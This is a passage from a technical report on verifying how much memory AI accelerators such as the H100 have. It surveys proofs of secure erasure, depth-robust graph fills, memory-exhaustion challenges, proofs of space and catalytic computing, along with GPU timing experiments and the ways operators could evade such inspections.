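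*One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) used pebbling results to build hash functions that have a short description but take a large amount of memory to compute. With these functions, Perito and Tsudik's scheme needs only a short message instead of one as large as the memory. However, according to Gil-Pons and colleagues, the computing time grows with the square of the memory size. That was acceptable for erasing a few kilobytes on microcontrollers, but an 80 GB memory holds 2.5 billion labels of 32 bytes, which squared is about 6 × 10¹⁸. At an assumed ten billion hashes per second, computing that many hashes would take about 20 years.

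A 2014 protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias is much faster, but Gil-Pons and colleagues note that it can provably erase only 1/32 of the memory. For an accelerator with a declared 80 GB, it would verify only 2.5 GB.

### A graph with four nodes

A small example shows how the deadline and the memory interact. Number four nodes from 1 to 4 and draw an arrow from each node to every later one. The labels are

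l₁ = h(1), l₂ = h(2, l₁), l₃ = h(3, l₁, l₂), l₄ = h(4, l₁, l₂, l₃).

The fill consists of l₃ and l₄, and the verifier asks for one of them at random. A chip that stores both labels can look up the answer without computing any hashes. Suppose instead that the operator has room for only one label. The table shows how many hashes each answer takes, depending on which label the operator kept. It ignores any scratch space needed for the calculation.

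| Label in memory | Hashes to answer "l₃" | Hashes to answer "l₄" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 |
| l₁ | 2 | 3 |
| l₂ | 2 | 3 |
| l₃ | 0 | 3 |
| l₄ | 3 | 0 |

If the deadline allows two hashes, an operator who stores one label can answer at most one of the two questions in time. The best strategy passes half of the time, as the sampling formula predicts when half of the fill is missing. If the deadline allows three hashes, any single label is enough to answer both questions, and the test no longer shows that the chip has room for two labels.

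This graph has a practical flaw. To compute l₄, the chip must hold l₁, l₂ and l₃ in memory at once, but the finished fill has only two labels. A third of the memory would be scratch space during the calculation, and the test could never show that the fill occupied it. The problem is much worse for large graphs of this kind, because the last node has every other node as a parent.

### Depth-robust graphs and the deadline

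Bursuc and colleagues define the property that makes the example work. Let m be the number of labels in the fill. A graph is (m, γ)-depth-robust if removing any set R of fewer than m nodes leaves at least m − |R| of the fill's nodes at the end of a path of γ or more remaining nodes. Removing a node represents knowing its label, so an operator who knows too few labels will face many challenges that take at least γ hashes to answer.

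The four-node graph has m = 2 and γ = 3. Removing any one node leaves a chain of three nodes that ends at node 3 or node 4, both of which are in the fill. With nothing removed, nodes 3 and 4 are each at the end of a path of at least three nodes.

Suppose the operator keeps M bits in memory and can compute at most q hashes before the deadline, and each label has w bits. If q is less than γ, Bursuc and colleagues prove that the chance of passing r rounds is at most

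(M′ ÷ m)ʳ + 2^(−w₀).

A "graph-restricted" operator may prepare the contents of memory in any way, but makes no speculative hash queries and never guesses an answer. For this operator, M′ is M ÷ w rounded up, and w₀ is w. M′ ÷ m is then the fraction of the fill that would fit in memory, so the first term is the same as the sampling formula. In the paper's example, 112 rounds reduce the chance that 6 KB of malware survives in a 100 KB memory to one in a thousand. The sampling formula gives the matching chance of detection, 1 − (1 − 0.06)¹¹² ≈ 0.999.

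The sampling formula omits the condition q < γ. If the operator can compute γ hashes before the deadline, it may still answer on time despite a missing label, as in the three-hash case above.

The proof has two steps. The first is to consider running the operator's program on every possible challenge, each time starting from the same memory contents. The program will use some labels before computing them, so those labels must have come from memory. If there were more than M ÷ w of them, M bits of memory would contain more than M bits of random hash output, which can happen only with tiny probability. The second step is to remove the nodes whose labels came from memory. Depth-robustness guarantees that many challenges still lie at the end of a long path, and each label on that path can be computed only after the one before it.

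The proof treats h as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are independent random values that can be learned only by querying it. Real hash functions are fixed public algorithms, so the proof is strong evidence, but not a guarantee, that the result holds for them.

Earlier proofs also restricted what the operator could store. Some assumed that it could store only whole labels, which rules out, for example, storing the sum of two labels and using one to recover the other. Bursuc and colleagues report that other researchers allowed such combinations and argued, based on conjectures that later proved false, that an unrestricted operator could do hardly any better. The graph-restricted proof applies to an operator that stores data in any encoding.

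### Applying the bound to 80 GB

At 32 bytes per label, 80 GB holds m = 2.5 billion labels. For a fill of that size, Bursuc and colleagues' construction gives γ = 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion. At the assumed ten billion hashes per second, a 10-millisecond deadline allows 100 million hashes, far fewer than γ, while a one-second deadline allows ten billion, which exceeds γ. The deadline therefore has to be under about 0.2 seconds, which is easily long enough for a typical network round trip.

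The limit is probably conservative. It counts every hash the operator computes, including those on different processors, but the hashes along a path must be computed one after another. Borrowing nine more GPUs would multiply q by ten without making the path faster to follow.

The bound is weaker if the operator can guess. Then w₀ becomes w − log₂ m − log₂ q, and M′ becomes M ÷ w₀, rounded up. For 32-byte labels and 100 million hashes, w₀ is about 198 instead of 256, so the operator's memory counts as 29 percent larger than it is. If the operator declares 80 GB but has only 64 GB, M′ ÷ m exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. It gives one only when more than about 23 percent of the fill is missing.

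Longer labels solve this. A 4 KB label takes about 128 times as much hashing, so the chip can compute only about 780,000 labels before the same deadline, well below the new γ of 17 million. The correction shrinks to about 0.13 percent. Even the 79 GB case can then be detected with 99 percent probability, using about 410 challenges instead of the 367 needed without the correction. Gil-Pons and colleagues chose 71 rounds for their microcontrollers, enough to guarantee erasure of 90 percent of the memory with a one in a thousand chance of failure. They considered it inefficient to aim for 99 percent, which would need hundreds of rounds. On a data-centre network, 700 rounds at 10 milliseconds each would take seven seconds.

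An honest operator must also be able to fill the memory completely. Bursuc and colleagues therefore require that a chip can compute the labels "in place", using the space for the m labels plus a small constant number of extra ones. Earlier depth-robust graphs did not have both this property and enough long paths for single-label challenges. Their graph has both, and is built recursively by joining two copies of a smaller graph through layers of connecting nodes, arranged so that new labels can overwrite old ones. The program and its working data still occupy some memory, 3.4 KB in their prototype, which matters for a sensor but not for a GPU.

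The extra layers require more hashing. For m = 2ᵏ labels, the chip computes (k² + k + 3) × 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 hashes. With k = 31, which gives 69 GB of 32-byte labels, the total is 4.3 trillion hashes, or nearly 2,000 per label. Hashing at the assumed rate takes about seven minutes if memory traffic does not slow the chip.

A lightweight version needs only 46 hashes per label and would finish in about ten seconds. It divides the fill into many graphs of 16 labels each, which reduces γ to 16. A γ of 16 is enough for a microcontroller that can barely compute one hash while the verifier waits. A GPU could compute millions of hashes in that time, so the lightweight version would be useless for testing a GPU across a network.

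The verifier also needs the correct labels, which in this protocol it has to compute independently. To test an 80 GB chip, the verifier must therefore compute trillions of hashes too. It can check the answers after the test, since only the operator is under time pressure, but it would still need a comparable machine.

### Making every answer depend on the whole fill

The graph ensures that each missing label takes a lot of computation to replace. Another option is to ask a question whose answer depends on every stored bit, so that even quick replacements add up to a noticeable delay. A memory-exhaustion protocol does this. Its original purpose is to keep a GPU's memory too full for the operator to run undeclared work, but it can also provide evidence about capacity.

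The verifier sends a 100-bit seed, and the chip expands it with a deliberately slow function into enough data to fill 99 percent of the memory. The chip could, for instance, make each block by applying the hash function SHA-256 many times in succession. Then the verifier sends a new 100-bit number, which the chip expands quickly, with one hash per block, into a mask as long as the data. The chip multiplies each bit of the data by the corresponding bit of the mask, adds up the results and returns a single bit, the remainder after dividing the sum by two.

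For a four-bit memory, the fill might be 1011 and the mask 0111. The products are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, an even number, so the answer is 0. An operator who had lost the last bit would know only that the first three products add up to 1, so the answer could be 0 or 1, depending on the missing bit.

If the operator has lost a substantial amount of data and cannot restore it in time, it will guess each answer correctly about half the time, regardless of how much is missing. Seven questions therefore catch the operator with a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁷, or 99.2 percent. Asking for random blocks instead would take hundreds of questions to find a missing gigabyte.

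The honest time is how long the answer takes with the fill in memory, and the cheating time is how long it takes to regenerate the missing part of the fill. The verifier rejects answers that take more than twice the honest time, so the scheme is secure only if the cheating time is longer than that.

Here is how slow the slow function must be. The blocks are independent of each other, so regenerating a fraction δ of the fill takes δ times as long as generating all of it. If generating the whole fill takes time T and the deadline is D, the protocol needs δT > D, or

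T > D ÷ δ.

With a half-second deadline, the fill must take at least 2.5 seconds to generate to catch a 20 percent shortfall, and at least 40 seconds to catch a 1.25 percent shortfall. If the operator can use other chips to help regenerate the missing part, the generation time T has to grow in proportion. A depth-robust graph avoids this weakness because even a small gap leaves some labels at the end of long paths.

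The half-second deadline is twice the time needed to compute the mask. An 80 GB mask takes 2.5 billion hashes, or a quarter of a second at the assumed rate. An H100 can read 80 GB from its own memory in 24 milliseconds, so the chip would spend most of its time hashing, which gives an operator time to bring in missing data from host memory. At 64 GB/s, the PCIe connection could deliver 16 GB in the quarter second an honest chip needs, enough to hide the entire difference between 64 GB and 80 GB. A faster way of generating the mask would bring the honest chip's time closer to 24 milliseconds.

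The operator could also have the CPU calculate part of the dot product. Replacing the dot product with a matrix multiplication might prevent this, because GPUs are much better than CPUs at multiplying matrices. The protocol is still a sketch, and its security depends on plausible assumptions about hash functions rather than a full proof. In theory, an operator could also secretly use the filled memory, since some computations can borrow it and restore its contents afterwards, but this would not help an operator who lacks the memory.

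As with the graph protocol, the verifier has to know the right answers. It can avoid storing 80 GB by generating the fill one block at a time, but it still has to do as much hashing as the operator, unless the operator proves that its answers are correct.

### Proofs of space

Proofs of space are designed to limit the resources the verifier needs. The idea dates from 2015, and they are usually used as an alternative to proof of work, in which people show that they have used computing power. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) defines a protocol with a long initialization phase, in which the prover stores N bits, and a short execution phase, in which the verifier checks them. The protocol is (s, t, ε)-sound if a cheater who stores at most s bits and takes at most time t in the execution phase convinces the verifier with probability at most ε. For the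 protocol to serve as evidence about capacity, s has to be close to N.

This differs from a proof of erasure in two relevant ways. The definition assumes that the prover gets no outside help during execution, which excludes the host-memory problem. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the constructions available when they wrote also needed memory on the order of m log m to prove storage of size m. A server with spare disk space has room for that overhead, unlike an accelerator whose entire memory is under test.

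A Merkle tree lets a verifier check a large fill with little data and computation. The operator hashes the blocks in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. To show that a block belongs to the tree, the operator sends the block and the neighbouring hash at each level. A tree over 2.5 billion blocks has 32 levels, so the evidence takes about a kilobyte and the verifier checks it with 32 hashes.

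But a valid path shows only that the block belongs to whatever data the operator used to build the tree. The operator could build the tree from zeros, which take up almost no memory, so the verifier also needs evidence that the root comes from the right fill.

Ball and Guan get this evidence from a succinct argument, a short proof that a computation gave a stated result. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. During initialization, the verifier sends a random seed x and the keys for the Merkle tree's hash functions. The prover computes the fill f(x), builds the tree and prepares a succinct argument that the root is correct. In the execution phase, the verifier requests the blocks at some random positions, and the prover must return those blocks with their paths, the root and the argument before the deadline.

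The verifier then checks one argument and a number of paths that grows with the square of log N. For 80 GB, N is 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits and (log₂ N)² is about 1,500. Checking that many paths takes tens of thousands of hashes, compared with the trillions needed to recompute the labels of a depth-robust graph. The verifier's total work also depends on constants that Ball and Guan do not calculate and on the computation needed to check the argument.

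Their main result is a proof of space that uses an ordinary function f with a known program instead of a random oracle. As far as they know, every earlier proof of space of this kind depends on the random oracle model or on special-purpose assumptions about hash functions, and they know of no clean property of real hash functions that would be enough to make the earlier proofs work. Using a known program also makes the succinct argument possible, because the argument is a statement about running that program.

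The function must expand a short seed into N bits in a moderately long time T, while no description much shorter than N bits can reproduce the output in a shorter time t. Ball and Guan obtain such a function by assuming that some problems solvable in exponential time require circuits of exponential size, even if the circuits can guess a solution and only have to check it. Complexity theorists already use this assumption to study whether algorithms can do without randomness.

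The proof is by contradiction. Under the assumption, there are generators whose output such circuits cannot distinguish from random strings. Almost no random string has a short description. If the generator's outputs had short descriptions that were quick to expand, a circuit could guess the description, expand it and compare the result with the string. The circuit would accept the generator's outputs and reject nearly all random strings, which the assumption rules out.

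Ball and Guan offer two versions. One also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and short non-interactive arguments for ordinary computations. An honest prover then stores about N bits and a cheater needs (1 − o(1))N, so the fraction a cheater can save shrinks to zero as N grows. The other version replaces these arguments with an older interactive kind that requires only collision-resistant hashing, but the honest prover must store a long encoding of the whole computation as well as the fill. In this version, if computing f takes time proportional to the square of its output length, an honest prover that fills 80 GB shows only that a cheater would need around 100 KB.

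Even the stronger version provides little assurance about an 80 GB memory. For a fill of n bits, it guarantees storage of n − C × n log log n ÷ √(log n) bits. Ball and Guan do not give a value for the constant C, saying only that it must be large enough. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the subtracted term is 85 percent of the fill, which leaves a guarantee of about 12 GB. With C = 1.2, nothing is guaranteed. Ball and Guan say that they aim to show feasibility in a simple way, not to provide a practical protocol.

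They also leave open what happens when one prover answers many verifiers at once. Ideally, 1,000 simultaneous tests would require 1,000 times the storage. Their method achieves this for a small number of tests, but they have no proof for an arbitrary polynomial number. The same question arises when a verifier tests every accelerator in a data centre, where the operator would gain if one stored fill could help answer challenges about another.

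## What a memory challenge cannot prove

The cryptographic proofs show that an operator with too little memory will probably fail if nobody helps and the deadline is short enough. They do not set an upper limit on how much memory an operator who passes might have.

### Hidden memory

Suppose a chip has 96 GB of memory and the operator declares only 80 GB. NVIDIA sold the H100 in both sizes, so the verifier could not detect the false declaration from the model name. The verifier fills 80 GB, and the operator answers every challenge correctly and on time. The other 16 GB stays free during the test, which is enough to hold the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. At 4 bits each, the same weights take up only 4 GB and leave 12 GB for working data.

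The verifier cannot detect extra memory by asking better questions, because it sees only the answers and when they arrive. A 96 GB chip declared as 80 GB can run the same program as an honest 80 GB chip and ignore its extra memory. The answers and their timing are then the same, so no test can reject the larger chip without rejecting the honest one just as often.

A memory challenge cannot prove that a chip declared to have 80 GB has no more than that. A chip with only 80 GB should fail if the verifier asks it to store 96 GB, but the operator of a larger chip can fail on purpose by sending wrong answers. The operator can also delay the results of tasks that run faster with more memory. Failing at 96 GB is therefore informative only if the operator wanted to pass, as would a cloud company that charges more for larger memories, but not a government hiding memory from inspectors.

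An upper limit on a device's memory has to come from other evidence, such as a physical inspection. Proofs of secure erasure assume an upper limit. Bursuc and colleagues, for example, assume that a device has 100 KB when they calculate how many rounds it takes to show that 6 KB of malware is gone. If the device had 110 KB, the malware could remain in the extra 10 KB while the device stored all the fill data in the other 100 KB. Cankaya likewise says that challenges can rule out free memory only if the device's capacity is known.

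### Where the data was

A correct answer shows that the operator could get the data before the deadline, but the data may have been on another device. Cankaya analyses this by grouping memory into response-time domains, which are sets of locations whose delays are too similar for the verifier's timing equipment to tell apart. A domain's size depends on where the verifier measures and how noisy the connection is.

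The paper gives these approximate delays, assuming that the timing device is attached directly to the server's network port:

| Location of the data | Delay |
|---|---|
| DRAM in the same server | 70–200 ns |
| DRAM in another server | 1–2 µs |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3–6 µs |

The figure for another server assumes remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory over the network with little software involved. Cankaya puts the timing noise at tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds if the server's software is tuned for speed. The extra delay of a remote read would then be roughly ten times the noise, so it should be detectable.

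This estimate combines measurements of separate components. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a timing probe on a network could distinguish one server's memory from another's, and none seems to have appeared since. The forum version of Cankaya's paper lists memory probes among the engineering problems ready for someone to take on.

A more distant verifier has to consider a much larger area where the data could be. If network delays vary by a millisecond, the verifier cannot tell the locations in the table apart. Light takes about 5 µs to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, so in a millisecond the operator could send a request to a building nearly 100 km away and get the data back.

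The table also covers only host memory, and accelerator memory is harder to test. A server's network card can usually reach host memory at least as quickly as it can reach HBM. If the verifier only asks for a stored block, an operator who keeps that block in host memory may answer as quickly as an honest one. The challenge therefore has to make the accelerator process the data, as the residency test by Monfared and colleagues does, so that the slow link between host and accelerator affects the total time. The accelerator also has to be faster at this processing than the host's own processor.

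#### Repeating and chaining the questions

Repetition can reveal a delay that is smaller than the noise. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes a method for checking the memory of small computers, in which a separate microcontroller times their replies over a link with several microseconds of random variation. The researchers increased the number of passes over the memory until a statistical test separated honest runs from runs that used slower memory. Checking all 4 GB of DRAM on one board took about half an hour on a single processor core.

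Averaging n replies reduces random error only by a factor of √n, so the number of replies needed grows with the square of the noise. To detect a 1 µs delay through 1 ms of noise, with the remaining error at a fifth of the delay, the verifier needs 25 million replies. Collecting them at one per millisecond takes about seven hours. Averaging also does not remove a constant offset. If the operator attributes the extra microsecond to a slow network switch, the verifier needs a trustworthy measurement of that switch's delay.

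Making each lookup depend on the result of the previous one also increases the delay. Suppose a fifth of the fill is in another server and a question involves a million such lookups. About 200,000 of them need remote data, which adds 0.2 to 0.4 seconds at 1–2 µs each. But if the other server has a complete copy of the fill, it can do all the lookups itself and return only the final answer, which takes one network round trip instead of 200,000. Chained lookups are therefore good at exposing a fill split between machines but poor at exposing one stored entirely elsewhere.

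#### Distance bounding and disconnection

Distance bounding can rule out a distant helper. The verifier times a very short exchange, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply must have come from nearby. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the EMV standard for payment cards detects relayed messages this way, by timing the exchange of 32-bit packets. The protocols Bursuc and colleagues propose request one stored block at a time because a lookup takes almost no computation, which lets the verifier set a tight deadline.

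The method is much weaker against a helper in the same room. Ten metres of fibre add only about 100 ns to a round trip, which is comparable to the noise. Most of the 1–2 µs delay in reaching another server comes from network cards and switches, and faster equipment would reduce it. Distance bounding can therefore rule out a helper in another building on physical grounds, but ruling out one in the next rack depends on assumptions about the operator's network.

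Cankaya's other option is to disconnect the machine physically. An inspector could unplug every network cable except the verifier's and check for radio links. The inspector also needs to see which machine is answering, because Bursuc and colleagues' protocols do not establish the device's identity. They assume that the verifier can identify it some other way, such as by looking at it.

A server still has its host memory and disks after the network is unplugged. The verifier can deal with these by filling them at the same time as the accelerators' memory. *Memory Wipes*, an account of experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design, explains that all the memory has to be full at once, because otherwise an operator could move data from one drive or server tray to another between tests.

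A simultaneous fill measures the total memory of the group, not the memory of each chip. A disconnected server declared to have eight 80 GB accelerators and 2,000 GB of host memory should have 2,640 GB in all, not counting disks. If one accelerator has only 40 GB, the total is 1.5 percent short, and about 300 random challenges would detect this with 99 percent probability. But if the server also has 64 GB of undeclared host memory, the operator can use it to make up the difference and pass. An accurate figure for the accelerators therefore requires an upper limit on the host memory, which the challenges cannot provide.

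A more ambitious solution is to build a monitor into the accelerator. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a small open-source chip underneath the HBM that would observe memory traffic directly and could sign snapshots of the memory's contents. This would give much better evidence of where the data was, but it requires new hardware, and the verifier would have to trust that the chip matched its published design.

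### Recomputing instead of storing

If the chip generates the fill from a seed, the deadline must be too short for the operator to recompute missing data on any hardware they might use. For a depth-robust graph, this means q, the number of hashes possible before the deadline, must be less than γ.

The design of the graph determines γ, but q has to be estimated because it depends on equipment that the verifier may never have seen. Amodo Design based its choice of γ for host memory on such an estimate. The researchers assumed a round trip of 1 millisecond, which they consider a safe overestimate for a data centre. They measured 40.9 million hashes per second on their processor, so q came to 40,900. Their graph lengths are powers of two, so they set γ to the next power of two above q, which is 65,536.

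These values satisfy the condition, but hardware 1.7 times as fast would violate it. Amodo Design took the hash rate from the machine it was testing, whereas a cheating operator could use a newer processor or a chip designed for that hash function. Amodo Design did consider help from the server's own accelerator. It chose different hash functions for host memory and HBM, each suited to the processor attached to that memory, so that neither processor would be much use for recomputing the other's data.

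A larger safety margin requires fairly little extra hashing with Bursuc and colleagues' graph. When the graph stores 2ᵏ labels, γ is also 2ᵏ, while the hashing per label grows only roughly as k². Increasing k from 16 to 17 doubles γ but adds 12 percent to the hashing. At k = 22, γ is about 4.2 million, a hundred times Amodo Design's q, and the hashing is 85 percent higher than at k = 16. Larger graphs also need more scratch space, which reduces the share of memory that the fill can cover.

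The blocks in the memory-exhaustion protocol are independent, so several chips can share the work of recomputing missing ones. If 1,000 similar chips can do this, the generation time needed to catch a 1.25 percent shortfall rises from 40 seconds to about 11 hours.

Estimates of an attacker's speed have been wrong before. SWATT, an early protocol for checking the memory of embedded devices, required a device to compute a checksum within a fixed time, on the theory that altered memory would slow it down. Bursuc and colleagues report that other researchers found several attacks on it, mainly because the designers chose the checksum and the time limit without a rigorous basis. The long running time also gave an attacker room to optimise the code and recompute missing data, which is one reason to use many short rounds.

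Some protocols avoid the estimate by making stronger assumptions. Karvelas and Kiayias also proposed a version based on hash functions that are hard to invert, whose proof assumes that the operator computes no hashes during the challenge phase. Gil-Pons and colleagues know of no practical way to enforce this. Sending random data also avoids the estimate, but it requires transmitting the entire fill, and the operator can still keep the data on another device.

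### Borrowing memory that is already full

Memory can still be of some use for other work even if its fill is intact. In 2014, Buhrman, Cleve, Koucký, Loff and Speelman introduced catalytic computing, in which a program borrows memory full of arbitrary data, changes the data as it works, and restores every bit at the end.

*Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (Chmel, Dudeja and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm by Cook and Pyne that uses borrowed memory to find out whether there is a route between two points in a network. In a small example, two routes lead from s to t, one through a and the other through b. Each point has a memory location containing an arbitrary number, which here stands for part of the verifier's fill.

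| Step | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contents | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Add s to a and to b | 5 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Add a and b to t | 5 | 12 | 7 | 23 |
| Subtract in reverse order | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The program saves the 23 before undoing the additions. Then it increases s to 6 and repeats the additions, and t reaches 25. The difference, 25 − 23 = 2, is the number of routes. The program then undoes the additions again and sets s back to 5. The fill is intact, and the program needed free memory only for the 23 and a few counters. The number of routes can be enormous in large networks, so the full algorithm works with remainders after division by a random prime.

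Chmel and colleagues consider the algorithm simple enough to use in practice, since it is slower than breadth-first search, the standard method, only by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of the network's size. Their paper extends the approach to other problems, such as measuring how many edits separate two strings of text.

Borrowing does not help a chip that lacks the memory pass the test, but it matters if the verifier wants to treat a pass as proof that the chip could not have been doing anything else.

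The main limit on this method is that an operator could use the borrowed memory as extra working space for an undeclared model but could not keep the model's weights there. Whenever an incompressible fill is intact, it leaves no room in that memory for anything else. The weights would have to be in other memory, just as catalytic programs read their input from a separate memory that they cannot change.

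Frequent challenges also interfere with the work. Halfway through the example, the location for *a* contains 12 instead of 7, and an operator who is asked about it has to recover the 7 before the deadline. If the question depends on the whole fill, the operator has to restore all of it, which takes about as long as the work done so far.

An operator can avoid this problem by reading the fill without changing it. *Graph Spectral Sparsification is in Catalytic Logspace* (2026) describes a technique called compress-or-random, in which a program first tries to use the borrowed data as a source of random numbers. If the data is not random enough for this, the program compresses it, uses the freed space, and decompresses it afterwards. A verifier's fill looks random, so the operator would mostly get random numbers, which are of little value because it can easily generate its own.

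It is unclear how much useful AI work could run in borrowed memory. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) notes that the theory describes only how the requirements grow with the size of the problem, and leaves out the physical resources needed to restore the memory. On an accelerator, restoring it would require extra memory traffic and time.

The security definition for the memory-exhaustion protocol handles this issue with an exception. If the fill covers 99 percent of the memory, the protocol must catch every calculation except those that need only the free 1 percent plus borrowed use of the rest. This exception is acceptable only if borrowed memory is not very useful in practice, which is a guess. The proof that random contents are no easier to exploit than arbitrary ones is also only a sketch, and it relies on unproven assumptions about how large the circuits for certain problems must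 be.

### How an honest operator can fail

An operator with all the declared memory can still fail a test, for example because the test tries to fill too much of it. Amodo Design's researchers could not overwrite the operating system or the drivers, and when their program took memory that the system needed, the system shut the program down or crashed. A verifier who demands the full nominal capacity would therefore fail every honest machine. The researchers hope that using a minimal version of Linux will reduce the memory they cannot wipe to less than 1 GiB in total.

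The operating system can also move part of the fill without the operator intending it. When host memory runs low, the operating system normally copies some data to disk and brings it back when a program needs it. The answers would then be correct but late, just as if the operator were cheating. Amodo Design's solution is to run the test with the system's highest privileges, so that the test can switch this behaviour off.

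Error correction repairs most flipped bits in memory, but one that gets through can make an honest operator fail. The risk depends on the type of challenge. An 80 GB fill has 2.5 billion blocks of 32 bytes, so a test that checks 367 randomly chosen blocks would hit a single damaged block about once in seven million runs. If each answer is instead a one-bit sum over the whole fill, the flipped bit makes each answer wrong half the time, and an honest operator has a 99.2 percent chance of failing a seven-question test.

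A fault while the chip is generating a graph-based fill can do even more damage. Each label depends on earlier ones, so an early error spreads to every label computed from it. The chip could end up with a full memory and almost no correct answers. The verifier can have the chip generate the fill again, since a random fault is unlikely to recur in the same way.

Tolerating a few wrong bits would let a cheater gain very little memory. *Fully Characterizing Lossy Catalytic Computation* (2024) shows that a program allowed to leave e errors in c bits of borrowed memory can gain roughly e × log₂ c bits of free memory. For 80 GB, log₂ c is about 39, so a cheater could gain only about 5 KB if the verifier read back the whole fill and tolerated 1,000 wrong bits.

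Late answers are likely to be the most common problem. In a benchmark that Cankaya cites, 99.9 percent of the timings fell within an 80 ns range. If the verifier sets the deadline so that 99.9 percent of honest answers arrive in time, and sends 367 challenges, the chance of at least one late answer is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁷ ≈ 31 percent.

The verifier can reduce false alarms by allowing a few failures and issuing more challenges. With 1,000 challenges and up to five failures allowed, an honest operator fails the test about 0.06 percent of the time. An operator with 79 GB instead of 80 passes slightly less than 1 percent of the time, if every challenge about a missing block produces a wrong or late answer. Tolerating ordinary delays therefore requires nearly three times as many challenges.

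In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, a 0.06 percent error rate still means about 60 false alarms per round of testing. Retesting those chips once would clear nearly all of them, and a cheater's chance of passing would rise but stay below 2 percent. This assumes that delays are independent, but real delays often come in bursts, when a network link is congested or another program is using the same memory.

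*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) measured how other programs affect memory access times. Access times shifted by hundreds of nanoseconds when a second GPU was using host memory through the same memory controller (the circuit that manages access to a group of memory chips), and by less than one nanosecond when it used a different controller. Running the test program in a container, a common way of separating customers' software, did not prevent the interference. On a shared machine, a neighbour's work could therefore use up much of the 1–2 µs margin between local and remote memory. The verifier could ask the operator to keep other work off that controller during the test.

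Some failures will remain ambiguous even after a second test. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray or a software bug. If inspectors treat every fault as a violation, false accusations could cause the agreement to collapse, but if they routinely accept technical excuses, a cheater can use the same ones. Cankaya recommends measuring the usual error rates before the system goes into use and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, which must end by attributing the failure to either a fault or deliberate cheating.

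## Timing experiments on single GPUs

To set a deadline, a verifier needs to know how fast an honest accelerator answers, how much its response times vary, and how much later the answer arrives when part of the fill is stored elsewhere. These numbers have to be measured on real chips. The most relevant measurements come from the residency test by Monfared and colleagues, which was meant to catch operators using a GPU's memory for undeclared work.

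### A 60 GB fill on an H100

The experiment filled 60 GB of memory on an H100. To answer a challenge, the GPU ran many copies of Argon2id, a hash function designed mainly for passwords. Argon2id deliberately uses a lot of memory and computes each block of its working area from earlier blocks, so a computer that is short of memory has to keep recomputing the blocks it discarded. Each copy made one pass over a 1 MiB working area.

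In each challenge, the GPU first combines the fill with a mask that it derives from the verifier's nonce. Each copy of Argon2id then mixes scattered parts of the fill into its own blocks. Challenges arrived at random intervals of up to 120 seconds.

Monfared and colleagues compared how quickly an H100 answered challenges when the fill was in its own HBM ("hot") and when it was in host memory ("cold"), which the GPU had to read over PCIe. In 550 measurements, the cold answers took over 350 milliseconds longer than the hot ones, whereas network delays might vary by about a millisecond. The hot and cold times also remained distinct when the challenges travelled over Google's cloud network, and when the GPU had accessed the fill shortly beforehand, which made its answers faster.

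In other runs, language models shared the H100 with the fill. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, needs 36 GB for its 72 billion weights even at four bits each, so the model and the fill together exceeded the H100's memory by over 10 GB. Part of the fill moved to host memory, and the answers became visibly slower. This run is the closest to a capacity test, because a chip with too little memory would also have only part of the fill in HBM. But Monfared and colleagues do not relate the delay to the amount of data that moved, so the result does not show how small a shortfall the test could detect.

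An operator in this position could pass the test by keeping the fill in HBM and moving the model to host memory. The model would then generate text much more slowly, which Monfared and colleagues regard as a deterrent. An operator whose chip has too little memory could not do this, because the fill would not fit even with no model running.

The test barely changed power consumption or the speed of text generation while a language model ran continuously for ten minutes, a period that would have included about ten challenges. Its main drawback was that the fill took up about three quarters of the chip's memory.

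Monfared and colleagues also tried three tests that keep the GPU constantly busy: hash puzzles, long chains of squarings, and matrix multiplications. These used more power, and the hash puzzles and squarings noticeably slowed the language model. All three tests mainly measure processing speed, but the hash puzzles might also give some evidence of memory capacity. Each thread needs 1 MB of memory, so a chip with less memory can run fewer threads and should solve puzzles more slowly.

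Puzzle-solving times are hard to interpret because they depend on luck and follow an exponential distribution. If speed were proportional to memory, distinguishing 64 GB from 80 GB with a 1 percent error rate in each direction would take roughly 430 puzzles. A faster processor could also make up for missing memory.

Monfared and colleagues did not set a formal threshold between hot and cold answers for the residency test or measure false-positive or false-negative rates, leaving both to future work. Even if a threshold had classified all 550 measurements correctly, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, that rate would mean around 500 false alarms per round of testing.

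### How much of the fill each challenge read

The size of the gap gives some indication of how much data the GPU read. According to NVIDIA's H100 data sheet, the version with the fastest memory reads its HBM at 3.35 TB/s. The data sheet also lists 128 GB/s for PCIe, but this adds both directions together, so data can enter the GPU at only 64 GB/s. Reading the whole fill once would take

60 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 18 ms from HBM, and

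60 GB ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 938 ms from host memory.

If each challenge had read the whole fill, the cold answers should have been at least 920 milliseconds slower. A gap of 350 milliseconds is much smaller. Monfared and colleagues estimate the gap as S ÷ B, where S is the amount of data read and B is the speed of the PCIe link. After allowing for the time an honest chip spends reading HBM, this gives

S ≈ 0.35 ÷ (1/64 − 1/3,350) ≈ 23 GB,

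or 38 percent of the fill. (Using 128 GB/s by mistake would give 47 GB, or 78 percent.)

The true amount could be much lower, because small scattered reads do not use the link at full speed. If a single copy of Argon2id made all its reads one after another, and each took half a microsecond longer over PCIe than from HBM, a delay of 350 milliseconds would correspond to 700,000 reads. At 1 KB each, they would cover 0.7 GB, about 1 percent of the fill.

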